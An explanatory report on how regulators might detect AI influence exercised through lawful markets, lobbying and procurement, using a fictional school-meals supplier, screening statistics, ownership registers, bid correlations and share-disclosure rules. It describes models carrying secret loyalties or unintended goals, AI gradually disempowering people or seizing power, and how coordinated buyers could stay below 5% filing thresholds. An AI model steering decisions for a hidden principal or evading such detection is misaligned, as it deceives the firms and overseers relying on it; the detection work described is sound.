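# Detecting AI influence exercised through lawful markets, lobbying and procurement

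## What it means for an AI system to gain influence by lawful means

An AI system exercises lawful influence when it changes prices, ownership, public policy, contracts or jobs through acts that are each legal. It may buy shares, set prices, bid for public work, pay lobbyists or choose whom to hire. People and companies have long sought influence in these ways. AI adds a difficulty because one model can advise thousands of organisations at once, or run companies itself. Many separate decisions may then favour the same outcome, even though nobody who signed them intended it. Competition authorities, securities regulators, procurement offices and lobbying registries each hold part of the evidence of this influence.

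Calder Provisions, a fictional company, supplies meals to schools. Its managers consult one commercial AI model on most decisions. On the model's advice, the company moves its frozen stock to a new warehouse operator, buys a small stake in a haulage firm, bids for a county's school-meals contract at a price the model calculated, and pays a registered lobbyist to argue for a stricter rule on recording storage temperatures. A manager reads each recommendation, finds it sensible and signs. No step breaks a law. After three years, an outsider comparing the decisions would notice that nearly all of them had benefited one maker of temperature sensors. The warehouse operator and the haulage firm are its customers, the bid specified its equipment, and the new rule would require every competitor to buy something similar. The decisions of forty other food companies that use the same model have gradually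 come to favour the same manufacturer.

The advice may be sound, since the recommended sensors may be the best on the market. Good advice and slanted advice look much alike to an outside observer.

### Two routes and four sources of the goal

At Calder, AI gains influence through people who act on its advice. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) lists hiring, investment and the choice of suppliers among the business decisions that companies may increasingly hand to AI. A person still signs, and may sincerely regard the decision as their own. The only record of the model's part, if there is one, is in chat logs that the company or the model's developer keeps. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in everyday use of language models, connects this route to a wider effect. If teams of people and AI produce work whose values differ systematically from those of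 people working alone, and such teams win because they are more efficient, economically important work will move away from human values.

The other route is for an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself with software tools, to act through accounts and companies. This already happens on a small scale. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, describes Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco where an agent named Luna decides on stock and prices and hires staff. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that in August 2026 Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, though Luna had forgotten the policy it had written.

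AI agents are not yet good at running businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which tests whether AI can make money in the real world. Three leading models each started five businesses, and every business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card and a way to take payments. All 15 lost money in the 77 hours, and the top-ranked model sold nothing. The trial was too short to settle what agents could earn in a year, but it did establish that the need for a bank account and a card is not an obstacle.

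Suppose now that Calder's model really does favour the sensor maker. The preference could have come from any of four places:

- The operator, meaning the business that set the model up for its customers, may have instructed it to recommend a partner's equipment.
- Someone with access to the training process may have given the model a secret loyalty, an undisclosed orientation to advance a particular principal's interests. (A principal is the person or organisation whose interests an AI system serves, openly or not.)
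- The model may have acquired a goal in training that its developers never intended.
- There may be no goal at all, only a bias that nobody chose. Perhaps the sensor maker's manuals were plentiful in the training text, and its name comes up first.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) explains the third possibility in familiar economic terms. A developer trains a model by rewarding it, but no reward captures everything the developer wants, just as no contract covers every contingency. So although agents optimise, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing".

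An unchosen bias can do as much economic damage as a planned one. Hadfield and Koh consider AI agents that shop for people and sometimes choose wrongly. Prices will still reflect what people want if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Those conditions fail if agents systematically favour certain marketplaces or a third party has manipulated them. The source of the bias still matters greatly to an investigator. A court can order a company to produce an operator's instructions, and a secret loyalty has a beneficiary with a motive. Nobody intended or wrote down an unchosen bias, so there is no culprit or document to find.

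### Why ordinary enforcement misses it

Most enforcement starts from a forbidden act. Cartel investigators look for an agreement between rivals, anti-corruption prosecutors for a payment to an official, and securities regulators for a trade on inside information. They then look for an email or a witness to prove it. At Calder there is no such act to prove. The evidence is a pattern of decisions, measured by how often they favour one party, across how many companies, and how they compare with what those companies would have chosen without the model. The county has a record only of the bid, and the lobbying registry lists only the lobbyist, so neither shows the whole pattern.

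The law of intent does not help much either. Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts can use existing doctrines to attribute an AI system's conduct to the humans behind it, because legal intent has never been a report on anyone's inner life. Courts already infer intent from conduct, ascribe it to corporations, and bind people to what their agents do. This argument is persuasive on who is liable when an AI system causes harm. It is less useful when nobody has broken a rule, because attributing a lawful purchase to Calder's managers only confirms that they made a lawful purchase.

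Shareholder registers, contract awards and lobbying filings also leave out AI systems, because they list only people and organisations, and AI systems are not legal persons. Gervais and Nay describe AI systems as "present in effect, absent as subjects of responsibility". Several US states have passed laws denying AI systems legal personhood, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). A bill in the Missouri House of Representatives would also void any appointment of an AI system as a company's officer, director or manager, and would bar AI from owning or controlling property. Such laws keep responsibility with human beings, but they also mean that a business in which an AI system makes every decision will file the same paperwork as any other.

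Sources differ on how much an AI agent can already do behind a human name. Gervais and Nay argue that an AI system can lawfully operate a limited liability company in several US states without continuous human oversight. Government Technology reported that Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, thought an agent could raise money or buy companies but probably could not start a limited liability company in her state, because the state's procedures include too many "human touches". Both can be right, since a person can found a company and then leave an agent to run it.

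A draft Delaware bill, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create a legal entity called an "Artificial Intelligence Company", with an AI agent as its manager and a single person or Delaware entity as its member. The company would have to include that label in its name and tell everyone it deals with who the member is. Courts would presume that the agent intended any consequences an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) support the bill because each company must keep a log of its activities and because a legal form makes an agent's conduct "visible, traceable, and accountable".

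Officials could see the records that companies submit, but the draft exempts those records from Delaware's public-records law. The administrator could share them with other state and federal agencies. According to Quinn, nobody had introduced the draft in the legislature as of 19 November 2026. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) oppose the whole idea and expect machine-only corporations to end up disempowering humans. They want a natural person in control of every AI system, but they too call for registration and for decisions that a court can read.

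A register of AI-run companies would have two gaps. It would not cover Calder, whose managers are human. Owners can also create AI companies at almost no cost and so split one activity among many, as Claudio Zucca points out in an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). Many of these companies may run on the same model, so a hundred entries in the register could amount to one decision-maker.

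### Gradual disempowerment and its critics

A slanted market for temperature sensors would be a modest harm, but many such shifts could add up to a larger one. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over the economy and the state without any sudden event. In their account, these systems serve human wants as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems depend on people. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, and around 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. A government that depends on taxpayers and soldiers has to keep them reasonably content.

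AI could remove that dependence. If AI systems do most of the work, households lose their wage income, strikes lose their force, and states can fund themselves from AI profits. Competition speeds the change, because companies that insist on close human oversight fall behind those that let AI decide. Economic power then brings political power, as it did for the tobacco industry, which shaped policy and public attitudes for decades. Kulveit and colleagues stress that none of this requires an AI system to scheme. Each system may do just what its user asked, while GDP grows and elections continue. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a similar end state, in which people keep formal authority but have lost effective influence, but adds that dependence on AI does not necessarily lead there.

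The argument relies more on incentives and analogy than on measurement. Its best historical parallel is the rentier state, a government funded by oil or similar income that therefore depends less on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues concede that many of these systems have no outside reference point for measuring how well they serve people. They propose indicators such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes.

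Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario leaves out society's resistance, since every feedback loop in it makes matters worse. People decide whether to adopt a technology and can organise against it, and such conflict has redirected technologies before. This is a fair criticism of the scenario as a forecast. But people resist what they can see, and lawful influence of the Calder kind is hard to see, so the resistance Jedlička expects depends partly on somebody detecting that influence.

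Other critics accept that AI will displace human work but disagree about who ends up in charge. They point out that companies have owners. If AI-run firms prosper, shareholders collect the surplus and can replace a system when they dislike what it does, and politicians can campaign against an economy that visibly impoverishes voters. These critics think power is more likely to pass to particular people, or to misaligned AI systems (ones whose goals differ from what their developers meant) that take it outright. Defenders of the gradual story reply that shareholders know little of what their companies do even today, that a chief executive who notices a harm cannot end it while competitors carry on, and that an AI system does not need legal rights if someone will lend it a name and a bank account.

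The disagreement affects what a regulator should look for. If power is passing to particular people, ownership and payment records may identify them, but a regulator could detect a drift that nobody is directing only by measuring the overall pattern.

Another view is that AI advice is an ordinary business tool. Hadfield and Koh observe that economists have largely studied AI this way, as something that companies build into production. Companies have long hired the same consultants and read the same trade press, and a company that loses money on bad advice tends to stop taking it. If forty food suppliers choose the same sensors, the most likely explanation is that the sensors are good value. Hadfield and Koh think this view is incomplete because agents now form and carry out their own plans, and copies of one agent repeat the same mistakes. Still, it is probably right about most companies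 most of the time.

### Screens, flags and the base rate

A regulator cannot investigate every company that takes advice from an AI model, but it can run a screen. A screen is a statistical test over many companies or bids that picks out those worth investigating. Each case it picks out is called a flag, which is a reason to look further but proves nothing by itself.

Two numbers describe how well a screen works. Its power is the share of true cases it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases it flags. The base rate, which is how common true cases are before screening, does not depend on the screen.

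If 10 of 10,000 companies are influenced by a slanted model, the base rate is one in a thousand. A screen with 90% power and a 5% false-positive rate, which would be respectable for such a test, would flag 9 of the 10 influenced companies and about 500 of the 9,990 others.

| | Truly affected | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | about 500 | about 509 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 9,490 | about 9,491 |
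| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Only 9 of roughly 509 flags are right, which is under 2%. In general, with base rate *b*, power *p* and false-positive rate *f*, the share of flags that are right is

*bp* / (*bp* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Here that gives 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.04995), or about 1.8%.

The screen is still useful. It cuts 10,000 companies to about 500 and keeps nine of the ten affected ones, so a flagged company is about 18 times more likely to be affected than one drawn at random. But the regulator cannot treat a flag as an accusation, because more than 98% of flagged companies are unaffected.

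Even if the screen caught all ten true cases, the share of correct flags would rise only to about 2%. The false-positive rate matters far more. For half the flags to be correct, it would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%, or one unaffected company in 1,100. The base rate matters just as much. If 1,000 of the 10,000 companies were affected, about two-thirds of the original screen's flags would be correct. But the figure of 10 in 10,000 is an assumption made for this calculation, and a regulator who screens for lawful AI influence has to guess the true figure.

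The obvious remedy is to run a second test on the flagged companies. With the same power and false-positive rate, it would leave about 8 true cases and 25 false ones, so about a quarter of the remaining flags would be right. This holds only if the two tests' errors are independent, and often they will not be. For example, a rise in the price of frozen storage could push innocent food companies towards the same supplier and the same bid in the same month, and both tests would flag them.

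## Counting independent decision-makers behind accounts, companies and bids

Before a regulator runs a screen, it needs to know how many separate parties are in the market. Official records would list Calder and the forty other food companies that use its AI model as 41 decision-makers. Some of them may have the same owner, and all of them take advice from the same system, so the real number could be much smaller. A regulator can start with identity records, which link companies and accounts to the people behind them. It can then check whether parties with different names make unusually similar choices.

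### Company codes and ownership registers

The most basic record is the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a code that banks and regulators use to tell apart the parties to financial transactions. More than 3.4 million organisations worldwide have one, according to GLEIF, the foundation that oversees the system. Anyone can look up which organisation holds an LEI and which other organisations own that organisation, but the chain of owners may end before it reaches a human being.

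Beneficial-ownership registers are meant to identify the people who ultimately own or control a company or account. In the EU, a beneficial owner is usually someone with at least 25% of a company's shares or voting rights, according to Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026), though the term also covers people who control a company in other ways. In 2018, Transparency International's Czech branch used Slovakia's public register to reveal that the Czech prime minister was the sole beneficiary of a large agricultural company.

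The EU opened its registers of company owners to everyone in 2018, but in November 2022 its Court of Justice struck down general public access, ruling that it intruded too far on privacy. At least eight countries immediately closed their registers, even to journalists. Under the rules that followed, outsiders must show a legitimate interest. The law presumes this interest for journalists, civil society groups and academics who work on money laundering, and for people who may do business with the company.

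Many countries have been slow to implement this. The detailed access rules were due by 10 July 2026, and on 25 September the European Commission sent formal notices to 18 member states that had missed the deadline or failed to report their new laws. In *Two months on*, Abbott Pugh (2026) found that by 25 November only Austria had passed a new law and put access into operation, with a decision on each request due within 12 working days. Germany, Poland and the Netherlands still had bills in parliament. He found no new steps in eleven of the 18 countries, although some, such as France and Luxembourg, already provided some form of access.

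These limits affect outsiders. EU law has entitled the competent authorities to full access since 2015. The limits still hamper detection, because a screen compares thousands of companies at once, and Transparency International EU reports that fees and one-by-one downloads were widespread even before the court's ruling. A university team, for example, would struggle to map the owners of every school-meals supplier in Europe.

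The United States has gone much further in restricting what it collects. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021, and from January 2024 around 32 million companies had to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). In March 2025 FinCEN's interim rule, *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension*, exempted all domestic companies. That left about 20,000 foreign ones (Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*). A final rule made the exemption permanent on 14 August 2026. Foreign companies registered to do business in the country must still report, but only their foreign owners.

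FinCEN has also announced that it will delete the information US companies and people had already filed. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* reports that twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October 2026 to overturn the rules and challenge the deletion, which they say breaks federal record-keeping law.

Banks remain a partial substitute because they must still ask a corporate customer who owns it when it opens an account. Since February 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026), they need to check again only if they learn something that casts doubt on the earlier answer or if their own risk procedures call for it. A US regulator that wants to know who owns 41 food companies may therefore have to ask many banks, and some of the answers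 will be years old.

Even a complete register of beneficial owners would probably miss Calder's stake in the haulage firm, because it is well below 25%. A full list of shareholders would show it. But in September 2026 the EU's Court of Justice held that EU company law does not require countries to disclose information on all shareholders, including minority ones (Stinga and Zachariou, 2026, *European court decides on public access to shareholder information*).

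### Proposals to identify AI agents

*How to Count AIs*, a law article on liability for AI agents, describes two ways to identify them. "Thin" identification ties each of an agent's actions to a human principal. "Thick" identification distinguishes agents from one another as lasting units with stable goals. Thick identification is much harder because agents can copy themselves, split and merge, and what looks like one agent is often a group of instances built on several models.

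Most current proposals aim at the thin kind. Estonia's government has drafted an "agent code", linked to a person in a shared register, so that authorities can check whom an agent is acting for. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports objections that the plan could create security risks and fail to meet its goals. The government has also narrowed the plan so that, at first, only individuals will be able to register, with one agent each. This leaves out the companies that do most of the bidding and lobbying.

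US Senator Mark Warner has drafted a bill to create a federal registry of trusted AI agents (CBS News, *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*). The Federal Trade Commission would set identity standards, and every agent would need a link to its human operator, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI代理人法案 促建立聯邦審核信任名單* (商傳媒, 2026). A separate House bill, focused on security, seeks national standards for finding, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents inside government and corporate networks, according to *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (IANS, 2026).

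Industry groups are working on digital credentials that an agent could present to those it deals with. GLEIF (2026) proposes "Agent Mandate Credentials", which would cryptographically prove an agent's identity, delegated authority and organisation. Hood (2026), in *AGTP-LEI*, a working document for internet engineers, describes a similar scheme, with a chain running from a legal entity through its human officers to the agent. With such a system, the county that received Calder's bid could confirm that the software submitting it acted for Calder with a named officer's approval.

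In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the permission was valid. They propose registering each AI system as a legal object linked to an identified legal person. They also believe that most organisations now contain AI agents that nobody approved and that directors often do not know about. If that is right, any register that relies on companies to declare their agents will miss many of them.

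*How to Count AIs* attempts the thick kind by proposing an "Algorithmic Corporation", which people would own and AI systems would run, and which could hold property and make contracts. Because control of the corporation's money would be valuable, the AI systems in charge would share it only with others that had the same goals, so each corporation would settle into a unit with one coherent aim. Nobody has tested this prediction about incentives. The count could also be wrong because AI systems with the same aim could run several corporations.

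If all of these schemes were in force, Calder's file would hold its LEI, its owner's name and perhaps a credential for the software that sends its bids. None of the schemes records which model's advice the managers followed, so two companies with unrelated owners and the same adviser would count as two independent decision-makers.

### How residual correlation works

When records don't show whether companies make decisions independently, a regulator can compare their behavior. Raw bids are a poor guide because every food company bids higher when fuel is expensive or a school is remote. Residual correlation corrects for this by measuring how closely two parties' decisions move together after accounting for everything publicly observable.

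The first step is to predict each bid from public data. A typical prediction adds together the general level of bids for that contract, the company's own usual level and the way that company normally responds to facts such as distance or the number of meals. Subtracting the prediction from the actual bid leaves the residual, the part that public information does not explain. The last step takes two companies, lines up their residuals for the contracts on which both bid, and calculates the correlation:

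*r* = Σ*e*₁*e*₂ / √(Σ*e*₁² × Σ*e*₂²),

where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the two companies' residuals, each averaging zero. A value of 1 means that the residuals rise and fall in exact proportion, and a value near 0 means that they are unrelated.

Here is an invented example, in thousands of dollars, with two rivals called A and B.

| Contract | Calder, predicted | Calder, actual | Calder's residual | A's residual | B's residual |
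|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 104 | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| 2 | 140 | 138 | −2 | −1 | +3 |
| 3 | 90 | 87 | −3 | −4 | −1 |
| 4 | 120 | 123 | +3 | +2 | −1 |
| 5 | 160 | 158 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

Calder's residuals correlate at 0.90 with A's and 0.08 with B's, so Calder and A seem to share something that the public data do not contain. It could be a common owner, a common adviser or an agreement, but it could also be a supplier who quoted both the same price that week.

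Five contracts are far too few to tell whether two companies decide their bids independently. The 41 companies form 820 pairs, and even if every company bid independently, about 15 pairs would match this closely over five contracts by chance. More contracts would reduce the number of chance matches. Competition authorities already use the same statistic to look for cartels in tenders.

The method also cannot detect a steady bias, which matters for Calder. The prediction includes each company's usual level, so the residuals contain only what varies from one decision to the next. If the model always raised a company's bids by 3% to pay for one maker's sensors, the increase would not appear in the residuals.

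### Do companies that use the same model bid alike?

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*. They gave each of 20 language models from 19 developers three different sets of instructions, as three companies might. The resulting 60 agents bid in simulated auctions in which the highest bid won, with 200 rounds at each of five settings. Each order for sale had six features, including its size, its urgency and the number of competing bidders.

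The researchers then acted as an auditor and removed whatever those features explained. They did this three times, with a better-informed auditor each time. The strictest auditor could see all six features, allowed for their combined effects, and tested its predictions on data it had not used to make them.

| What the auditor took into account | Two agents on the same model | Two agents on different models |
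|---|---|---|
| Two features | +0.110 | +0.023 |
| All six features | +0.059 | +0.000 |
| All six, with combined effects | +0.053 | +0.0001 |

Half of the apparent link between agents on the same model came from ordinary responses to facts that the weakest auditor did not account for. The other half remained, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.030 to 0.078, while the link between different models disappeared. In forecasting, however, errors are correlated across different developers' models. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because good forecasters all approach the same truth, whereas an auction has no single right bid.

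The result is less general than it appears from the headline figure, which comes from a single temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At the other four temperatures, the strict auditor's confidence interval included zero. But the correlation fell steadily as temperature rose, which supports the idea that it is real and that added randomness weakens it. The correlation also differed between developers, ranging from +0.17 to −0.05.

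A correlation of 0.053 is very small. To detect it in a single pair of companies 90% of the time, with a 5% false-positive rate, an auditor would need about 3,000 auctions in which both bid. Few caterers ever bid for that many contracts. Xu and colleagues could detect the correlation because they knew which agents shared a model and averaged over 60 pairs.

Small correlations still add up across a large group. If *n* companies all have a correlation *r* with one another, their unexplained decisions average out only as well as those of

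*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent companies. For 41 companies and a correlation of 0.053, that is about 13. However many more companies adopted the same model, the figure would never reach 19. This calculation borrows a number from simulated auctions in which the agents set their own bids. At Calder a manager reviews each recommendation, which may weaken the link, or may not if the manager nearly always signs.

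Xu and colleagues also prove that auditing one company's prices at a time can miss harm that comes from how several companies' bids relate to each other. Competition authorities therefore need data on the whole market.

### When honest bidders already look alike

Collecting more data is the usual response to a weak signal. Xu and colleagues tested whether this works in a live market, the auctions to supply blocks for Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that gains a new block of transactions every few seconds, and specialist firms called builders bid for the right to supply each block. The auctions suit this test because the bids are public and both sides have lasting identities. The data covered 77,684 bids from 39 bidders over 24 days. Public information left 44.5% of the variation between bidders unexplained.

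A screen with a 5% false-positive rate has to set its threshold above the correlation of 95% of innocent pairs. If innocent bidders had nothing in common, their correlations would be pure luck, and the threshold would shrink towards zero as the data grew. The researchers tested this on the 55 pairs that had met in at least 3,000 auctions, varying the amount of data thirtyfold and comparing the real bids with shuffled ones, which have no real link. With more data, the threshold fell from +0.153 to +0.028 for the shuffled bids, but only from +0.910 to +0.893 for the real ones.

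More data removes chance correlations between bidders, but not those that reflect real similarity. Much of the similarity came from operators that each lawfully ran several identities, in one case six. After removing the operators they could identify, Xu and colleagues still needed a correlation threshold of +0.81. Excluding pairs that bid at nearly the same moment lowered it to +0.50, but this assumes, without proof, that such pairs share equipment. Even +0.50 is 20 times the threshold that chance alone would require. The pairs a screen would flag first, with correlations of up to +0.992, each belonged to a single operator and were doing nothing wrong.

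Nobody has established that all the remaining pairs are innocent. Xu and colleagues call them "lawful-or-unattributed", and if some of them were coordinating, the true threshold would be lower. Ethereum is also an unusual market. Its builders do not use language models to bid, and they draw on many of the same pending transactions, so their bids may have more in common than those of catering firms. A regulator would have to measure the threshold separately for each market. But if food tenders were roughly similar, a same-model correlation of 0.053 would be about a tenth of the threshold.

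### Counting decision-makers with the Herfindahl index

Xu and colleagues conclude that the bids cannot separate a conspiracy from lawful shared operation, and that regulators should ask a question they can answer, namely how many independent decision-makers a market contains. Competition authorities already have a tool for this. The Herfindahl index adds up the squares of every firm's market share:

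*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ².

For five firms with 20% each, the index, which is the sum of squared shares, is 5 × 0.2² = 0.20. Dividing 1 by the index gives the effective number of decision-makers, here 5. If three of those firms act as one, the shares become 60%, 20% and 20%, and the index rises to 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.44. The effective number drops to about 2.3, although five names still appear on the bids. Joining two firms raises the index by twice the product of their shares, so misjudging whether two large firms are independent changes it far more than misjudging several tiny ones.

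In one day of Ethereum data, the result depended heavily on which bidders were counted as separate. Shares are of leading bids, because the archive does not record which blocks were delivered.

| How bidders were counted | Number | Herfindahl index | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each identity separately | 40 | 0.0655 | 15.3 |
| Grouped by known operator | 23 | 0.2277 | 4.4 |
| Grouped by known operator and by similar bidding | 20 | 0.2782 | 3.6 |

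Grouping 40 identities into 23 operators raised the concentration index by 247.5%. The market was as concentrated as one with four or five equal competitors, although it had seemed only as concentrated as one with about 15.

This result depended mostly on ownership labels. Similar bidding helps identify identities that share an operator, but it does so inconsistently. With a threshold of 0.80, it found 95.8% of the pairs known to share an operator and wrongly flagged 5.4% of the others. False matches can still outnumber true ones when few pairs share an operator. Forty identities make 780 pairs, so if 24 of those pairs shared an operator, the method would flag 23 true pairs and about 41 false ones. The test also covered only six operators. Without labels, similar bidding raised the index by 42% to 143%, depending on the settings. At one setting, it split a single operator in two and merged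 two separate ones.

Even the labels were incomplete, because they covered only builders that had won a block. A beneficial-ownership register would cover losing bidders too. The lack of that coverage is one practical drawback of the American decision to stop collecting ownership information from domestic companies.

An authority can report that a market has four effective competitors without accusing anyone or proving an agreement, and can use that count when it reviews a merger or designs a tender. But the method has to treat grouped identities as a single decision-maker, even if they are only partly correlated. Identities with the same Ethereum operator had a typical correlation of +0.906, so counting them as one is reasonable. Agents on the same language model had a correlation of only 0.053 in the simulated auctions, so counting them as one would be badly wrong. Calder and its forty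 fellow users amount to somewhere between one and 41 decision-makers, probably much nearer to 41 in how they price individual bids.

If all 41 companies chose the same sensors, a regulator also could not tell from the index whether they had chosen well.

### Monoculture and the choice of baseline

This problem is part of a wider one called algorithmic monoculture, which Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalised in 2021. In a monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same or similar models, so their choices and errors coincide. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) gives the example of someone who applies to several banks for a loan. Suppose each bank wrongly refuses 10% of good applicants. If three banks err independently, all three refuse only one good applicant in 1,000. If they share one model, they could all refuse one in ten. Kleinberg and Raghavan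 showed that a shared method can be the best choice for each firm and still leave society worse off.

Cohen and colleagues also distinguish two sources of shared error. Some errors come from randomness in the learning procedure, and rerunning it can correct them. Others come from gaps in the training data, such as a group of good borrowers that the data happened to omit, and rerunning the procedure on the same data does little to correct these. A preference for one sensor maker that came from the abundance of its manuals in the training data would be an error of the second kind, so forty-one companies could word their questions differently and still get answers that favor that maker.

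Monoculture is harder to measure than to define, because observers must decide how much agreement to expect from independent models before they can call any of it excessive. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that the choice of this baseline can determine whether they find excess agreement. The criticism carries extra weight because Raghavan helped to define the problem.

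If two independent models each answer 80% of questions correctly, the simplest baseline says they should both be right or both be wrong 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). But if half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model has a 60% chance of getting each of the others right, each still scores 80% and they agree on 76% of questions. An observer using the simple baseline would then report eight percentage points of excess agreement between unrelated models.

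Jo and colleagues found this effect in two sets of test results that earlier researchers had used as evidence of monoculture. One set covered 72 language models and 14,042 questions, and the other covered 451 models and 11,994 questions. When they accounted for the difficulty of each question, the excess agreement shrank sharply, and for some pairs of models it changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

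That does not prove the models are independent. The same researchers showed that measured agreement also depends on which models are compared. When they looked only at OpenAI's models, the models seemed almost unrelated, because any question they all got wrong just looked hard. The similarity appeared when the researchers added other developers' models, some of which answered those questions correctly. Similarly, in a test on income predictions, forty models of one type looked independent until the researchers added other types. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

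Xu and colleagues' auction experiment stands up fairly well to this criticism. It applied the same baseline to pairs on the same model and pairs on different models, and it included 19 developers, so the difference between the two groups is harder to explain away than either number alone. Their Ethereum results show the opposite danger, because a richer baseline made the screen weaker. When they removed five broad patterns that accounted for 85.8% of the variation, the real correlations fell only slightly, while those produced by chance doubled.

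In an investigation of Calder, the choice of companies to compare may matter more than the formula. If the regulator examined only the 41 companies that use the model, their shared preference for certain sensors would look like a fact about the market, just as OpenAI's shared mistakes looked like the result of hard questions. The regulator would need to include food companies that use a different model or none, but the records needed to identify them do not yet exist. It should also choose a baseline before seeing the results, because a manufacturer with a good statistician could otherwise propose one that makes the pattern disappear.

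## Reading trading and shareholding records

Share trading leaves more detailed records than most other channels of influence, because regulators have spent decades looking for manipulation and insider dealing. These records have good information on who traded what and when, but almost none on whose advice a trader followed.

Suppose the haulage firm in which Calder bought its stake is listed on a US exchange and has 100 million shares. An investment fund uses the same AI model as Calder. The model recommends the firm, and the fund's manager agrees and orders 50,000 shares.

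### What one order leaves behind

In the United States, the order enters the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) mandated in 2012 after regulators struggled to reconstruct a sudden market crash in 2010. The fund's broker reports when it received the order, how it split the order, where it sent each piece and which pieces it changed or cancelled. Exchanges report the resulting trades. Each electronic entry has a time stamp, to the millisecond or finer, and a code for the customer's account, so a regulator can follow the 50,000 shares across many trading venues. Tracing the account to a person takes an extra step, because in February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report the names, addresses and birth years of individual US customers.

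The EU's MiFID II, which has governed securities trading since 2018, requires more information about algorithms. When an investment firm reports a trade for a portfolio it manages, it has to identify the person or algorithm that made the investment decision and, separately, the one that carried it out. A companion regulation, RTS 6, requires firms to test trading algorithms before using them, monitor them in real time, keep records and be able to shut them off.

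These tags would still not record the advice. MiFID II counts trading as algorithmic only if a computer sets the terms of an order with little or no human intervention. Here a manager made the decision, so the firm would report the manager's code, and perhaps the code of the algorithm that executed the order. Firms also make up their own algorithm codes, so if ten firms let the same model trade for them, it could appear in the reports under ten unrelated codes.

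*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on trading agents built on language models, finds a similar gap even when an agent places the order itself. An audit trail still shows what the agent ordered "but no longer why".

### Why steady buying triggers no alert

Surveillance software searches order records for signs of known offences. In spoofing, for example, a trader tries to move the price by placing large orders he does not intend to fill. A typical alert flags an account that posts unusually large sell orders, buys a small amount at the resulting lower price, and cancels the sell orders within seconds. Other alerts flag accounts that trade with themselves, push up the price just before the market closes, or buy shortly before good news. An analyst then reviews the flagged trades and may ask for the trader's messages.

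A fund that buys shares and keeps them does none of this. If about a million of the haulage firm's shares change hands each day, the 50,000 the fund buys are 5% of the day's trading. At that pace it would need 98 trading days, or nearly five months, to buy 4.9% of the company. It would have cancelled few orders, sold nothing and had no inside information.

Ten funds doing this at once would together account for half of each day's trading and would probably push up the price, so they would be harder to overlook. But an alert that checks one account at a time would show only ten modest buyers, and an analyst who asked each fund for its reasons would get the same sensible case for investing in haulage.

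### Ten funds, 49% and no 5% filing

The US has separate disclosure rules for large shareholdings. They attribute stock to anyone who, alone or jointly, has the power to vote or sell it, whereas company registers use 25% ownership tests. The SEC shortened the main filing deadlines in October 2023.

| Filing | Who must file | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 13D | Anyone who passes 5% of a listed company's voting shares and does not qualify for the shorter form | Five business days |
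| Schedule 13G, a shorter form | Passive investors with more than 5% but less than 20% | Five business days |
| Schedule 13G for institutions | Funds, banks and similar institutions with more than 5% and no aim of influencing control | 45 days after the quarter ends |
| Form 13F | Managers with discretion over at least $100 million of certain US-traded securities, mostly shares | 45 days after the quarter ends |

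If each of the ten funds stops at 4.9 million shares, they hold 49% of the haulage firm between them and none has to make a 5% filing. That much stock would usually decide a contested shareholder vote. Lowering the disclosure threshold to 3% would not solve the problem, because seventeen funds with 2.9% each would hold slightly more than 49%.

Form 13F would reveal the positions only after a delay, and only if the funds' managers are large enough to file it. If the funds started buying on 2 January, they would own about 3% each when the quarter ended on 31 March. The public might not see those figures until 15 May, when the buying would be nearly finished, and the full 4.9% might not appear until mid-August. The form also has no field for a manager's reasons for holding a stock.

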